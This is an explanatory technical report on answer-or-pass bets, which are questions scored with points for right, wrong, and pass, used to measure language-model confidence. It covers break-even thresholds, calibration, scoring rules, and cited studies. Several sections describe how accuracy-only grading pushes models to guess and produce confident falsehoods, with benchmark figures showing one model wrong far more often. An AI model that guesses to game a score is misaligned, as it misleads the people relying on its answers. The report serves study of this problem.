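# Answer-or-pass bets as a measure of a language model's confidence

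## What an answer-or-pass bet is

An answer-or-pass bet is a question with stated points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a pass. Researchers use such bets as one way to measure how sure language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are of their answers. For example, a prompt might ask "Does Canberra lie further south than Cape Town?" and tell the model to reply yes, no or pass. A correct reply earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2, and a pass earns nothing. (The answer is yes, by a little over one degree of latitude.) Under this scoring, answering gains points on average only if the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being right, so a "yes" or "no" suggests fairly high confidence and a pass suggests lower confidence.

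To pass is to decline to answer under the payoff; papers also call this abstaining, refusing or deferring. The Canberra bet is a made-up example. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, used the same points, +1, −2 and 0, but as a reward during training on logic puzzles and competition mathematics. In their prompts for finished models, they set penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100.

### Why read confidence from a choice

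A model's answer alone doesn't show how confident the model is. A model that is 51% sure the answer is yes replies "yes", and so does a model that is 99% sure. In *Gender, Confidence, and the Mismeasure of Intelligence, Competitiveness and Literacy*, Harrison, Ross and Swarthout (2024) criticize intelligence tests for people for the same reason, since a multiple-choice answer shows at best which option the person thinks is most likely. They also object that such tests usually don't pay people for answering truthfully. When they corrected both faults on a standard test of pattern puzzles, each correction changed the measurement.

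A model can be asked to state its confidence as a percentage, but it faces no penalty for misstating it. People who get no reward for an honest figure may pick a round number to save effort, or one that flatters them. An answer-or-pass bet penalizes overconfidence. A model that is right half the time and answers anyway loses half a point per question on average.

Research on paid online work uses the same device. *Double or Nothing* is about workers who label pictures for machine learning. They answer questions such as whether a photograph shows the Golden Gate Bridge, and they may choose "I'm not sure" instead of yes or no. The paper designs payments under which workers do best by attempting only the questions they are confident enough about.

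Those workers receive money, whereas the points in a prompt are only words, and experiments are needed to show whether they affect a model's choice. An incentive also does not ensure that the model knows its chances of success, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes about its own, very similar scoring rule.

### Confidence, expected score, calibration and coverage

A model's confidence, p, is the probability it assigns to its own answer being correct, to the extent that it has one. A model with p = 0.8 on "yes" assigns an 80% probability to Canberra being further south. The definition is qualified because p cannot be observed directly. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), a study of mostly small open models facing such bets, treats p as unobserved and tests only what a policy based on p would imply for the model's choices.

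The expected score of an answer is the average of its possible scores, each weighted by its probability. At p = 0.8, answering the Canberra question has an expected score of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points, which is more than the 0 points for passing. At p = 0.5, the expected score is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 points, so passing is better. A guess made at p = 0.5 may still be right and earn a point, but many such guesses would average about −0.5 points each.

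A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70 of every 100 answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The standard example is a weather forecaster. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) cites the statistician A. P. Dawid's version, in which it must rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. *Do you know what you know?*, a quiz on the website Understanding Uncertainty, separates calibration from knowledge. A player who averages 7 points per question out of a possible 25 has lost 18, which the quiz might divide into 11 for "not knowing" and 7 for "not knowing what you know". Someone who claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time loses points of the second kind.

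A model can therefore be calibrated but useless. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and reports 0% confidence in every answer has no calibration error, while one that is always right and reports 0% has the largest possible error.

Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers. Suppose a model gets 100 bets that score +1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If it answers 60 and passes on 40, its coverage is 60%. If 45 of its answers are right and 15 are wrong, it ends with 45 − 30 = 15 points. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) sets up the choice in this general form, with a separate score for each outcome. It divides the total by what a perfect run would earn, here 100, so this model gets 0.15. If the model had also answered the other 40 questions and got half of them right, it would have gained 20 points, lost 40 and finished at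 −5. A model that always passes scores 0, which is the baseline that any policy of answering has to beat.

### Verbal confidence and P(True)

Verbal confidence is the probability of being correct that a model states, in words or figures, when asked. Moon first obtains an answer and then asks, in a second turn, how likely it is to be correct. The method needs only the text of the reply, so it works with commercial models whose internals are not public. Its weakness is that models tend to be overconfident, as Moon notes from earlier work. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions from dozens of fields, reports a calibration error alongside each model's accuracy. In the results that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, most models had calibration errors above 70%. Those results come from older models on questions so hard that no reported accuracy reached 30%, so they don't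 show how large the error is on easier questions.

P(True) measures a model's confidence using the probabilities behind its text instead of the confidence it states. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next piece, and for many models a researcher can read these probabilities directly. Moon, who credits the method to Kadavath and colleagues (2022), starts with the forced answer, which the model gives when the prompt does not allow a pass. A fresh conversation then shows the model this answer and asks whether it is correct, with two lettered options. P(True) is the probability of the letter for "correct", averaged over both orders of the options to cancel out any leaning towards the first letter. If the probability of "correct" is 0.8 in one order and 0.7 in the other, P(True) is 0.75. Moon treats P(True) as a probability of being right only after recalibration,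 which compares it with results on questions whose answers are known. If only 60% of the answers with a P(True) near 0.75 are correct, then 0.75 should count as 0.6.

Both methods return a number for each question, while a single bet shows only whether the model chose to answer or pass. To make that choice, however, the model has to act on its confidence.

### From exams to language models

Exams offered bets of this kind to people long before anyone tried them on machines. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists national exams that deduct marks for wrong answers or used to, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE, the AMC contests of the Mathematical Association of America, and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE. The instructions state the marking scheme, so candidates can work out when a guess is worth making. In the JEE, an entrance exam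 for engineering colleges, a question with one correct option earns 3 marks for the right choice, loses 1 for a wrong choice and gives 0 for a blank. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) divides the candidate's task into judging one's own confidence and using that judgement to decide whether to answer, and treats the second step as simple arithmetic once the first is done. In an early trial of the bet on a language model, the paper also gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, the JEE marking scheme and the option to skip questions.

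A common exam formula sets the deduction for a wrong answer so that blind guessing gains nothing on average. With N options, a wrong answer loses 1/(N − 1) of a mark. On a four-option question, the expected score for a random choice is therefore 1/4 × 1 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) includes this formula in its prompts to language models and tells them to abstain if they are not confident. For a yes-or-no question, the formula gives a deduction of 1. The Canberra bet deducts 2, so answering is worthwhile only if the model's chance of being right is well above one half.

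Engineers working on machine recognition reached the same idea. Dalitz, in *kNN Confidence and Rejection*, credits C. K. Chow with the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to assign an input to any class. Chow's work in this area goes back to *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957). When a machine reads characters, sending an unreadable letter to a human clerk takes extra work, but misreading it may be worse. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, describes an optimum rejection rule and works out how errors fall as rejections rise. The rule accepts the most likely class only when its probability exceeds a threshold, which is set by the relative penalties for an error and a rejection. An answer-or-pass bet has the same structure, except that the model under test has to apply the threshold itself.

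Most tests of language models adopted neither the deduction nor the reject option. They count correct answers and give nothing for anything else. Under this accuracy-only grading, a guess never scores worse than a pass. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that does not know someone's birthday. Guessing "September 10" has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues prove that passing is never the best choice under a grader that awards only 1 or 0, whatever the test-taker believes. Every pass gets 0, and some other reply would get 1. If the list of possible replies is finite, at least one of them has some chance of being correct, so its expected score is above 0. Of ten prominent benchmarks they examined, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave very little.

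*Is That Your Final Answer?* (2025) calls this arrangement "exam odds". It also defines "Jeopardy odds", named after the television quiz, where a wrong answer loses as much as a correct one earns, and "high-stakes odds", where a wrong answer loses 20 times as much. A loss of 2 is near the low end of that range.

Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and their comparison shows how accuracy-only grading affects a ranking. They asked the questions once without any scoring rule and once with an instruction never to pass.

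| Model and prompt | Passed | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 63.2% | 16.0% | 20.8% |
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 2.6% | 20.6% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, told never to pass | 1.5% | 21.8% | 76.7% |
| o4-mini, told never to pass | 0.4% | 20.2% | 79.3% |

Without a stated rule, o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it is wrong more than three times as often as GPT-5-mini. When both models are told to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so the earlier gap reflected willingness to guess rather than knowledge. If the first two rows are scored at +1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass, GPT-5-mini gets about −26 points per 100 questions and o4-mini about −133. A model that passed on every question would have scored higher, at 0. But neither model was told of any such penalty before answering, so these totals are not evidence of how either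 would bet.

For the same reason, an error penalty does not make a bet if the model isn't told about it before answering. Kalai and colleagues observe that error penalties for language models have traditionally been hidden in this way, and they propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring next to the question. Their main aim is to stop rewarding hallucinations, the confident falsehoods that a model produces when it guesses. The bet can therefore be used both to measure confidence and to discourage guessing. This report covers the first use and draws on work about the second where it supplies evidence.

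Someone who wants fewer false statements may be content with a model that passes often, for whatever reason. For the bet to measure confidence, the model has to pass on the questions where its confidence is low, and its passes have to depend on the stated points. Moon warns against taking a rise in passing as proof of either, because merely telling the model that it may pass can produce such a rise.

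## How the payoff sets the break-even accuracy

The stated points determine how confident a model has to be before answering pays better than passing. In the Canberra bet, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2 and a pass earns 0. A model that is right with probability p is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected score of its answer is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2 = 3p − 2.

A pass always scores 0, so answering is better when 3p − 2 is above 0, which happens when p is above 2/3. The expected score for answering is −0.2 at p = 0.6, where the model does better to pass, and +0.1 at p = 0.7, where it does better to answer. The two choices are equally good at p = 2/3, which is the break-even accuracy, t.

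Counting answers gives the same figure. Each wrong answer cancels two correct ones, so a model breaks even when it gets two of every three answers right.

The rule assumes the bettor wants only to maximize its expected score. A bettor that minds a loss more than it values an equal gain would require a higher p before answering. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, add the condition that the model's internal confidence is well calibrated. A model that has 80% confidence in each of a batch of answers but gets only 60% of them right applies the rule correctly to the wrong value of p. It expects to gain 0.4 points per answer, so it answers every question, but it loses 0.2 points per answer on average.

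### Other penalties

For an error penalty L, the expected score of an answer is p − L(1 − p), or (1 + L)p − L. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, set this to zero and obtain the general break-even point:

t = L/(1 + L).

| Error penalty L | Break-even accuracy t | Expected score of an answer at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 (50%) | +0.6 |
| 2 | 2/3 (67%) | +0.4 |
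| 3 | 3/4 (75%) | +0.2 |
| 4 | 4/5 (80%) | 0 |
| 9 | 9/10 (90%) | −1.0 |

The threshold rises with the penalty, quickly at first and then very slowly. Raising the penalty from 1 to 2 adds 17 percentage points, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds less than one. Mohamadi and colleagues used penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 in their prompts, which correspond to thresholds of about 50%, 83%, 96% and 99%. The last step quadruples the penalty but raises the threshold by only three points.

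The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of being right are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Answering is better than passing when the odds are greater than L to 1.

A researcher who wants a particular threshold t can rearrange the formula and set L = t/(1 − t). In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues proposed instructing the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and stating in the same instruction that a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. One of their examples mistakenly pairs t = 0.75 with a penalty of 2, which belongs to a threshold of two-thirds. The formula gives a penalty of 3, and their 2026 paper has the correct pair. The error would matter in a prompt, because at p = 0.7 the model should pass according to the stated threshold, but the stated penalty makes an answer worth +0.1 points.

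Wang and colleagues show the model only the points, never the break-even accuracy, so the model has to work it out for itself, or at least behave as if it had.

### Points for passing

Some bets also pay for a pass. Let a correct answer gain g, a wrong answer lose l and a pass score s. Answering is better when

gp − l(1 − p) > s, which means when p > (s + l)/(g + l).

With g = 1, l = 2 and s = 0 this gives 2/3 again. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of prompts that encourage models to withhold doubtful answers, mainly used +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", which makes the break-even accuracy (0.4 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.7. If the pass had earned nothing, it would have been 0.5.

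Answering is a real bet only if a pass scores less than a correct answer and more than a wrong one. In one of their more extreme variants, Zong and colleagues offered 40 points for a pass and kept the payoffs for correct and wrong answers at +1 and −1. The formula then gives a break-even accuracy of 20.5. Since a probability can't exceed 1, passing is best even for a model that is certain of its answer. In another variant, a correct answer earned 100 points, a wrong one lost 1 and a pass earned 0.4. The break-even accuracy is then 1.4/101, or about 1.4%, so almost any guess is worth making.

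The break-even accuracy depends only on how much a correct or wrong answer earns relative to a pass. In the main setting of Zong and colleagues, a correct answer earns 0.6 more than a pass and a wrong one earns 1.4 less. Dividing 1.4 by 0.6 gives an error penalty L of about 2.33, so the break-even accuracy, L/(1 + L), is again 0.7. Subtracting the pass payoff and dividing by the gain from a correct answer turns any bet with three payoffs into one that scores +1 for a correct answer, −L for a wrong one and 0 for a pass.

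Kalai and colleagues use this in their 2026 paper to replace the penalty for errors with a reward for passing. A penalty of L is strategically equivalent to a reward of t = L/(1 + L), with errors scoring 0. In the Canberra bet, for example, adding 2 to each payoff turns +1, −2 and 0 into 3, 0 and 2, and dividing by 3 then gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 2/3 for a pass. Kalai and colleagues preferred the reward for their experiment on four leading models because its incentive is easier to see. If a pass earns 75% of the credit, a guess is worthwhile only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

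*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* uses another version, which gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. The expected score of answering is then p − t. For t = 2/3, the three versions compare as follows.

| Version | Correct | Wrong | Pass | Lead of answering over passing at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error penalty | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Reward for passing | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.13 |
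| Expected score p − t | 1/3 | −2/3 | 0 | 0.13 |

Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, doesn't change the choices of a bettor that maximizes expected score. A bet at +100 for a right answer, −200 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass has the same break-even accuracy as one at +1, −2 and 0. Answering's expected lead over passing differs in size, but in both bets it is positive above p = 2/3 and negative below. Any number added to the answers must also be added to the pass. Adding 1 point only to the answers would turn the Canberra bet into +2, −1 and 0, with a break-even accuracy of one-third.

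Experiments have tested whether language models treat equivalent bets alike. Zong and colleagues, testing mainly OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, report that multiplying all the payoffs left performance nearly unchanged. Kalai and colleagues found similar performance with penalties for wrong answers and with rewards for passing, but they describe that comparison as small.

The choice of version changes how large a result looks. With a reward of 0.9 for passing, a model can beat the always-pass score by at most 0.1 points per question. With the equivalent error penalty of 9, it can gain up to 1 point per question over passing and lose up to 9. Moon reports scores on both scales wherever the choice of scale affects how they are interpreted.

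### Yes-or-no questions

On a yes-or-no question, a low probability for one answer is a high probability for the other. Let q be the probability that the model gives to "yes". In the Canberra bet, the expected score of saying yes is 3q − 2. Saying no is right with probability 1 − q, so its expected score is 3(1 − q) − 2 = 1 − 3q. The first is positive when q is above 2/3 and the second when q is below 1/3. The best policy therefore has three parts:

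- say yes if q is above 2/3;
- say no if q is below 1/3;
- pass if q is in between.

A model with q = 0.2 should answer "no", which has an 80% chance of being right and an expected score of 0.4. A model with q = 0.6 should pass, because "yes" would lose 0.2 points on average and "no" would lose 0.8. The break-even accuracy applies to p, the model's confidence in the answer it favours. On a yes-or-no question, p is the larger of q and 1 − q, so it is never below one half.

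With payoffs of +1 and −1, the break-even accuracy is one half. The favoured answer always has at least that probability, so passing never has a higher expected score than answering. The two are equal only at q = 0.5, and at q = 0.51 saying yes already has an expected score of +0.02. A model that followed the payoff would answer every question where it leaned even slightly toward yes or no, and we would learn no more from its answers than under ordinary accuracy scoring. To make passing worthwhile, the loss for a wrong answer has to exceed the gain for a correct one. For any loss L above 1, the model should pass when q lies between 1/(1 + L) and L/(1 + L). That range is a third of the scale at L = 2, half of it at L = 3 and four-fifths at L = 9.

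Questions with many possible answers don't have this problem. Kalai and colleagues discuss a "net score" that adds 1 for each correct answer and subtracts 1 for each wrong one. Guessing an unknown birthday has an expected score of about −0.99 under these payoffs, so passing is better. On a yes-or-no question, the same payoffs never make passing better than choosing the likelier answer.

### Exam deductions

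The exam formula, which deducts 1/(k − 1) of a mark for a wrong choice among k options, has a much lower break-even accuracy than the Canberra bet. Putting L = 1/(k − 1) into L/(1 + L) gives t = 1/k, the chance of guessing correctly at random. With four options, a wrong choice loses a third of a mark, so the break-even accuracy is 25%.

The probabilities of four options add up to 1, so the most likely option always has at least a 25% chance of being correct. That is the break-even accuracy, so choosing this option never has a negative expected score. A candidate who can rule out one option and has no preference among the other three gains 1/3 − 2/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of a mark on average by guessing. Passing is as good as the best guess only when all four options seem equally likely. The deduction removes the expected gain from blind guessing but gives a candidate who maximizes expected marks no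 reason to leave a blank.

This limits what the formula can measure. *Check The Scoreboard* applied it to 31 language models and found that their ranking stayed close to the ranking by plain accuracy. Such a result is likely because a model with accuracy a that never passes scores a − (1 − a)/(k − 1), which rises steadily with a. Models that answer everything therefore have the same order under both methods. When a model does pass under this deduction, a higher expected score can't be the reason.

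Passing can be the better choice only if the penalty is larger than 1/(k − 1). If a model gives 50% to its top choice among four options, the expected score for answering under the exam formula is 0.5 − 0.5/3, or about +0.33 marks. With a penalty of 2, the expected score is −0.5, so the model should pass.

### Several bets on one answer

*Check The Scoreboard* also includes confidence-based marking, a scheme from Gardner-Medwin's work in education. The model gives an answer and one of three confidence levels. Level 1 earns 1 point if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Level 2 earns 2 or loses 2, and level 3 earns 3 or loses 6. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected scores are p, 4p − 2 and 9p − 6.

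Level 2 is better than level 1 when p is above 2/3, and level 3 is better than level 2 when p is above 4/5. These thresholds also appear in the table of penalties, for L = 2 and L = 4. Moving from level 1 to level 2 adds 1 point if the answer is correct and subtracts 2 if it is wrong, which is the Canberra bet. Moving from level 2 to level 3 adds 1 more point or subtracts 4 more. The scheme is therefore equivalent to two answer-or-pass bets on the same answer, and the chosen level shows how many the model accepted. At p = 0.75, the three levels have expected scores of 0.75, 1 and 0.75, so a model does best to accept the first bet and decline the second.

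Tan and colleagues extend the idea to a bet at every possible threshold. The model states a confidence c, and the scoring treats it as having answered every bet with a threshold below c and passed on the rest. A bet has a positive expected score if its threshold is below the true p and a negative one if it is above. The model therefore gets the highest expected score by honestly stating c = p, because it then answers exactly the bets with a positive expected score.

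The researcher can weight some bets more heavily than others. If the bet at threshold t has a weight of 2(1 − t), a model that states a probability c earns 1 − (1 − c)² in total for a correct answer and loses c² for a wrong one. If its true probability of being correct is 0.8, stating 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.96 − 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.64, while stating either 0.6 or 1 gives only 0.60. This rule gives a point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts that penalizes the squared distance between a stated probability and the outcome. It gives finer information than a single bet, but it requires the model to state a number instead of only choosing whether to answer.

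### The cost of a wrong choice

Wang and colleagues work out how much a model loses, in expected score, by choosing the wrong side of the threshold. They call this loss regret. If p is below t and the model answers, it expects L − (1 + L)p points less than the 0 it would get for passing. If p is above t and the model passes, it gives up an expected (1 + L)p − L points. Since L = (1 + L)t, both cases reduce to the same formula:

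cost of a wrong choice = (1 + L) × the distance between p and t.

In the Canberra bet, making the worse choice lowers the expected score by three times the distance between p and two-thirds. Near that threshold, answering at p = 0.65 loses 0.05 points and passing at p = 0.7 loses 0.1. Further away, passing at p = 0.95 loses 0.85 points and answering at p = 0.2 loses 1.4. The largest losses are 1 point for passing when the model is certain to be right and 2 points for answering when it is certain to be wrong.

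A small misjudgement close to the threshold therefore loses the model few points. If the true probability is 0.7 but the model puts it at 0.65, it passes and gives up 0.1 points on average. This tolerance is useful when the goal is good decisions from a model with only a rough sense of its chances, but it is a drawback for measurement, because the incentive to choose correctly is weakest at the confidence levels where the bet is supposed to separate an answer from a pass. Raising the penalty from L = 2 to L = 9 increases the average loss from being 5 percentage points on the wrong side of the threshold from 0.15 to 0.5 points. But it also moves the threshold from 67% to 90%, so a researcher cannot strengthen the incentive at two-thirds by raising the penalty alone. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same factor would put more points at stake without moving the threshold, but the loss from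 a misjudgement would remain the same share of what a correct answer earns.

Wang and colleagues calculate regret from the model's stated confidence, which may be far from its real chance of success. At L = 2, a model that states 90% confidence and answers has no regret by this measure, because its choice is consistent with that confidence. If it is right only half the time, it still loses half a point per answer on average. Calibration therefore has to be checked separately.

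### One question and a whole set

The break-even accuracy applies to each question separately, not to the average over a set of questions. Average accuracy can be above two-thirds even if many of the answers were bad bets. Suppose a calibrated model faces 100 questions and is 95% confident in its answers to 40 of them, 70% confident on another 30 and 40% confident on the remaining 30. The table gives the average results for three policies.

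| Questions answered | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 2 | Score at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 71 | 29 | 71% | 71 | +13 | −190 |
| The 70 at 95% or 70% | 59 | 11 | 84% | 59 | +37 | −40 |
| The 40 at 95% | 38 | 2 | 95% | 38 | +34 | +20 |

With a penalty of 2, the model scores above zero by answering everything, because its 71% accuracy is above the two-thirds break-even point. But it would have scored higher by passing on the 30 questions it was least sure of. Its 40 surest answers add 34 points and the next 30 add 3, while the last 30 lose 24, an average of 0.8 points each. An average accuracy above two-thirds shows only that answering everything scored better than passing on everything.

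In Moon's formula, when a pass earns t and an error earns 0, a policy's gain per question over always passing is coverage × (accuracy − t). On the penalty scale, the gain is 1 + L times as large. For the policy that answers 70 questions, this is 0.7 × (0.843 − 0.667) × 3 = 0.37 points per question, or 37 over the set. Answering the last 30 questions as well raises coverage from 0.7 to 1 but cuts the margin of accuracy over t from about 18 percentage points to about 4, so the score falls.

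Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, treat the two ideas as separate problems. In the first, which is Chow's, errors and rejections have stated penalties, and the solution is to apply the break-even rule to each question. In the second, the system should answer as many questions as possible while keeping its average error below a target. They prove that the best solution to the second problem also answers the surest questions first and stops at a cut-off. This cut-off is never stricter than the target and is usually looser, because very sure answers lower the average error, which lets the system also answer some questions where its chance of error is above the target.

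An instruction to be right at least two-thirds of the time is a different task from a bet with a break-even accuracy of two-thirds, as the 100 questions show. The model can meet the two-thirds target by answering everything, including the questions at 40%, but it then ends with 13 points instead of the 37 it would get by answering only the 70 surer questions. If the target is 80%, the model gets 84% of the 70 surer questions right, so it can also answer an average of 7.5 of the questions at 40%. The best policy is then to answer each of those 30 questions with a probability of one in four.

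The last three columns of the table also show that the best policy depends on the penalty. The model should answer every question when there is no penalty, 70 questions when the penalty is 2, and only 40 when it is 9. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that the prompt should state the threshold, because a model that doesn't know it has no single policy that is best in general, unless the model is always correct.

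Too much passing can be hard to detect from the total score. At L = 2, a model that answers only the 40 surest questions loses just 3 of the 37 available points, because the 30 other questions worth answering were each worth only a tenth of a point on average. If the 30 results are independent, a model that answers those questions needs at least 20 correct answers to avoid losing points on them. With a 70% chance on each, it falls short by chance about 27% of the time, and the model that passed too often would then finish ahead. Comparing the models' choices shows the difference immediately, because only one of them answered the 30 questions.

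## What an answer or a pass reveals about confidence

If a model follows the break-even rule in the Canberra bet, an answer shows that its confidence p is above 2/3, and a pass shows that p is below 2/3. The choice doesn't show how far above or below. The model answers at both p = 0.7 and p = 0.99, although it expects 30 errors in 100 such answers at 0.7 and only one at 0.99. When it passes on an open question, it may have no idea of the answer, or it may have one in which it is 65% confident. A pass on a yes-or-no question is more informative, because confidence in the favoured answer is never below 1/2, so p must lie between 1/2 and 2/3.

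A single choice also can't show whether the model followed the rule, because a model that answers every question regardless of the points would have answered this one too. Researchers need more choices from the same model to check this and to narrow the range for p.

### The same question at several penalties

Suppose a researcher asks the Canberra question four times, with error penalties of 1, 2, 4 and 9. The break-even accuracies are 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and 9/10. If the model answers at 1 and 2 but passes at 4 and 9, its p is above 2/3, since it answered at L = 2, and below 4/5, since it passed at L = 4.

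| Answers at L = | Passes at L = | Confidence p |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 2, 4, 9 | below 1/2 |
| 1 | 2, 4, 9 | 1/2 to 2/3 |
| 1, 2 | 4, 9 | 2/3 to 4/5 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 9 | 4/5 to 9/10 |
| 1, 2, 4, 9 | none | above 9/10 |

Testing more penalties gives narrower brackets. The researcher can also choose each penalty based on the model's previous choice, for example by starting at L = 1 and moving to L = 3 if the model answers. If each new threshold falls in the middle of the remaining range, seven bets locate p to within one percentage point. But measuring very high confidence requires very large penalties. To separate 0.97 from 0.99, the researcher needs a threshold near 0.98, which means a penalty of 49.

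Each bet should be in a new conversation, because a model may repeat its earlier choices if they are in its context. The answer also has to stay the same across penalties. If the model answers "yes" at one penalty and "no" at another, the two choices concern the probabilities of different answers, so the bracket has no clear meaning.

Four bets with two choices each allow 16 patterns, but the table has only five. Each of the other 11 contains a pass at one penalty and an answer at a higher one, which no bettor with fixed beliefs would choose. For example, passing at L = 2 requires p to be at most 2/3, but answering at L = 4 requires p to be at least 4/5. The choices must therefore be monotone, meaning that once the model passes, it also passes at every higher penalty.

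Monotonicity holds even for a bettor that wants more margin than the break-even rule requires. Raising the penalty from 2 to 4 makes a wrong answer worse but doesn't change the payoff for a correct answer or a pass, so an answer that wasn't worth giving at the lower penalty can't become worth giving at the higher one. The brackets are less robust, because a cautious bettor would fall in a lower bracket than its confidence warrants.

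Moon tests for monotonicity because the test doesn't require knowing p, and found reversals on as many as 40% of the questions put to one model. A reversal doesn't prove that the model ignores its confidence. The stated threshold might change the model's beliefs, as Moon points out, and random variation in the choices could add reversals. Monotone choices are also weak evidence that a model uses its confidence. A model that always answers or always passes is perfectly monotone, and one that chose by tossing a coin would produce one of the five permitted patterns on about 31% of questions (5 in 16).

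### The share of answers over repeated samples

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce an answer on one run and a pass on the next. The share of runs with an answer depends on the penalty and the amount of noise in the choice as well as on p, so a model that answers on 80 runs out of 100 isn't necessarily 80% confident. A model with p = 0.8 that follows the rule answers on all 100 runs at L = 2 and on none at L = 9, and shares in between come from noise in the choice.

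Suppose the odds that a model answers equal its odds of being right divided by L. At p = 0.8, the odds of being right are 4 to 1, so the model answers on 67% of runs at L = 2 and 31% at L = 9, even though its confidence is the same. If its choices were less noisy, so that the odds of answering were the cube of that ratio, it would answer on 89% and 8% of runs, respectively.

The penalty at which the share falls to one half is more informative. In both versions of the example, this happens at L = 4, where the break-even accuracy equals the model's true confidence, 0.8. Moon fits this kind of curve to choices where the prompt stated the probability that an answer was correct, and reports the curve's steepness and effective threshold separately. To get a probability from the share itself, a researcher has to compare it with the model's actual accuracy, for example by checking how often the model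 is right on questions it answers in about 80% of runs.

### From many bets to a scoring rule

With a bet at every threshold, the bracket shrinks to a single number and the average payoff becomes a scoring rule, which awards points for a stated probability based on the outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters get their highest expected score by stating the probability they actually hold, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a lower expected score.

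A single bet is proper only in the weaker sense. Suppose the model states its confidence and the researcher places the Canberra bet for it, answering whenever the stated confidence is above 2/3. Reporting its true confidence never lowers the model's expected score, but a model whose confidence is 0.7 would have the same expected score if it stated 0.99.

The average over all thresholds is easiest to work out in the version that rewards passing, where a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and a pass t. Let c be the model's confidence, and let y be 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. The model answers at every threshold below c and earns y each time, which contributes c × y to the average. At thresholds from c to 1 it passes and earns t, and the integral of t over that range is (1 − c²)/2. The average over all t from 0 to 1 is therefore

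cy + (1 − c²)/2.

Since y is either 0 or 1, y² equals y, and the same quantity can be written as

(1 + y)/2 − (c − y)²/2.

The squared distance (c − y)² is the Brier score of the answer. The average payoff is a term that depends only on whether the answer is correct, minus half the Brier score.

At c = 0.8, a correct answer earns 0.8 from the thresholds where the model answers and 0.18 from those where it passes, for a total of 0.98. A wrong answer earns only the 0.18 from passing. Acting on c when the true probability is p lowers the expected average by (c − p)²/2, so this scoring rule is strictly proper.

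Tan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any positive weighting of the thresholds gives a strictly proper rule. Strict propriety also matters when scoring rules serve as training rewards. If the error-penalty version weights every threshold equally, a correct answer at confidence c earns c points and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c). A wrong answer then loses 1.4 points at 90% confidence and 3.6 at 99%, so this rule penalizes near-certain errors far more than the Brier score does. Moon cites Schervish (1989) and Ehm and colleagues (2016) for the converse, that proper scoring rules are mixtures of elementary threshold scores. The payoff of an answer-or-pass bet is one of these elementary scores, apart from its scale and a term for correctness.

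Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing how much weight each threshold gets. A single bet at L = 2 puts all the weight on a threshold of two-thirds, while the Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The derivation also assumes that a model that passes at one threshold passes at every higher one, so that c is the threshold at which it switches from answering to passing. If a model switches back and forth, a researcher can still average its payoffs, but no single c describes its behaviour.

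The term (1 + y)/2 is higher on average for more accurate models. It averages 0.95 for a model that is right on 90% of questions and 0.75 for one that is right on half of them. The more accurate model can therefore score higher even if it judges its own chances much less accurately, so a comparison of confidence should use only the squared term.

### Bets of variable size

Letting a bettor choose the size of its stake does not necessarily give a graded measure of its confidence. Under the simplest scheme, a stake of s coins wins s if the bettor is right and loses s if it is wrong. A bettor with confidence p expects to gain ps − (1 − p)s = s(2p − 1). When p is above one half, each further coin staked raises the expected gain by 2p − 1, so the largest permitted stake is best whether p is 0.51 or 0.99. When p is below one half, the smallest stake is best. If the bettor maximizes expected coins,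 its stake therefore shows only whether p is above one half, just as in an answer-or-pass bet with L = 1.

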